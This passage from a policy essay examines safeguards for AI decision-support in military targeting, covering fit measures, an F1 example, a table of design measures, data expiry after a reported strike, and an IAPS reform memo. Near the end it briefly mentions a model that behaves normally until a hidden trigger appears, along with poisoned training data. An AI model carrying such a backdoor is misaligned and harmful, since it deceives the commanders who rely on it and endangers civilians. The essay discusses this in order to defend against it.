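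*Representational fit* concerns the picture the system gives its users, including whether the data are current and detailed enough, whether the system shows its uncertainty and detects unusual patterns, and whether staff understand the result.

*Inferential fit* is about explanations, and Pfaff is mainly interested in *abduction*, inferring the most plausible explanation of something surprising. For example, vehicles may be unusually far apart to avoid detection. Staff would list rival explanations, including that nothing special is happening, and score how well each fits the evidence and what else they know. They would also ask whether the best explanation is good enough to act on, given the risk the commander accepts.

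*Adaptive fit* covers whether decisions are good and improve with feedback. Staff would rescore all the measures each cycle and track the trend.

Most of these measures depend on judgement, but one that Pfaff suggests for spotting unusual patterns has a standard formula. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real, *recall* is the share of real items that the tool flags, and the F1 score combines them:

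F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 40 missile launchers are in the area. One tool flags 300 vehicles, of which 30 are launchers, so its precision is 0.10 and its recall 0.75. Another flags five vehicles, of which four are launchers, so its precision is 0.80 and its recall 0.10. Both have an F1 score of about 0.18, so a commander who saw only that score couldn't tell them apart. But the first tool gives the analyst 270 other vehicles as possible targets, while the second misses 36 launchers.

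Pfaff writes that the measures "could include" those he lists, and he reports no trial of them. F1 is well established for classifiers, but that doesn't show that a cell with better fit makes fewer mistaken strikes. He concedes that one measure may be subjective and that staff can assess a decision fully only after they have carried it out. In targeting, a full assessment may be impossible even then, because the cell may never learn who was in a vehicle. Two groups could test the measures by scoring the same recorded exercises separately. If their scores disagreed, or didn't predict the errors the organisers had planted, the measures would need more work.

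### Design measures and what they cost

Each of the following measures addresses a particular failure, and staff or circumstances can defeat every one of them.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | What can defeat it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates on data | Old entries stay in use | Staff renew entries without looking | Analysts' time |
| Links between databases | A correction never reaches the main record | The link spreads false entries too | More people can see secret sources |
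| Independent second source | Shared-source error | The second source copied the first | Time, and scarce sensors |
| Named owner for each hand-over | Everyone assumes that someone else checked | The owner lacks information or power | Extra duties, and a risk of scapegoating |
| Usable power to stop | A strike goes ahead despite doubts | Fear of superiors, or too little time | Some real targets escape |
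| Outside review | The cell judges its own conduct | Reviewers can't see the records | Delay, and a risk of leaks |

An expiry date must do more than display a warning, since commanders reportedly set such warnings aside before the Minab strike. The software could keep an expired entry off the target list until somebody renews it. It should also require a recent image for renewal, because staff repeatedly revalidated the Minab entry without correcting it. This may take less work than it seems. In an invented example, checking 10,000 fixed sites in a country's file for half an hour each per year would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time analysts. Difficult sites would take longer, but routine checks in peacetime are easier to staff than 1,000 checks in the week before a war.

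Linking databases can spread useful information but make it harder to tell whether sources are independent. A link would have carried the analyst's remarks about the school to the people choosing targets. But once two databases copy each other's entries, an analyst who consults both may mistake one source for two. If each copied entry keeps a PROV statement of where it came from, the analyst can see that there is only one source.

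A named owner is accountable for what passes from one person or tool to the next. For example, the owner of the hand-over from classifier to ranking tool might have to confirm after every update that the scores still mean the same thing. Naming an owner enlarges the accountability surface, but it also makes that person easy to blame. The owner therefore needs the test results and the right to refuse an update.

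The power to stop is easier to use if it applies to one target at a time. An officer who can only halt the whole cell will hesitate to do so over one doubtful lorry. Holding that lorry for a few minutes to get another image disrupts less, though sometimes the target will leave during the hold and later kill someone. Filler extends this point to whole systems, arguing that a commander who refuses a more precise AI tool merely because it is less proven may be accepting avoidable harm.

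In their memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose a broader set of reforms. Besides an accountable individual, logs and reasoning traces, they want people to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. They also want lawyers to review decision-support systems as a "means or method of warfare", as states already do for new weapons. The Pentagon would pay for tests in realistic simulated "military ranges" and for defences against tampering, such as corrupted training data. Suppliers would have to state how far their systems can be interpreted, and commanders and technical staff would receive training along with the operators.

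The tests and purchasing standards address faults that a commander in a hurry can't find. For example, a model might behave normally until a hidden trigger appears, and an analyst looking at one label would have no reason to suspect it. Training alone is a weaker remedy, since trained doctors still followed faulty advice.

The memo doesn't estimate how much time these reforms would take. If a proper check takes six minutes, 40 targets take four hours at each stage, and three stages before a strike take twelve. A cell that has to keep its old pace would probably comply by clicking through the checks faster. It might be better for one person to check the original evidence fully and for later stages to examine only what has changed, with a second full check for the most dangerous strikes. More warnings also add to the workload, and Ahmed and colleagues describe how repeated alerts lead people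 to ignore the important ones.

A full log would help an enemy who stole it, because someone who knows that the minimum score is 0.60 can experiment with camouflage until a launcher scores 0.59. The log therefore needs protection, but officials can also use secrecy to hide embarrassing entries from outsiders. One solution is to store a copy where the cell can't alter it and give security-cleared inspectors the power to read it and question staff. The inspectors could publish totals without revealing sources or settings, so legislators would at least learn how many strikes used an AI tool and how many relied on an expired record.
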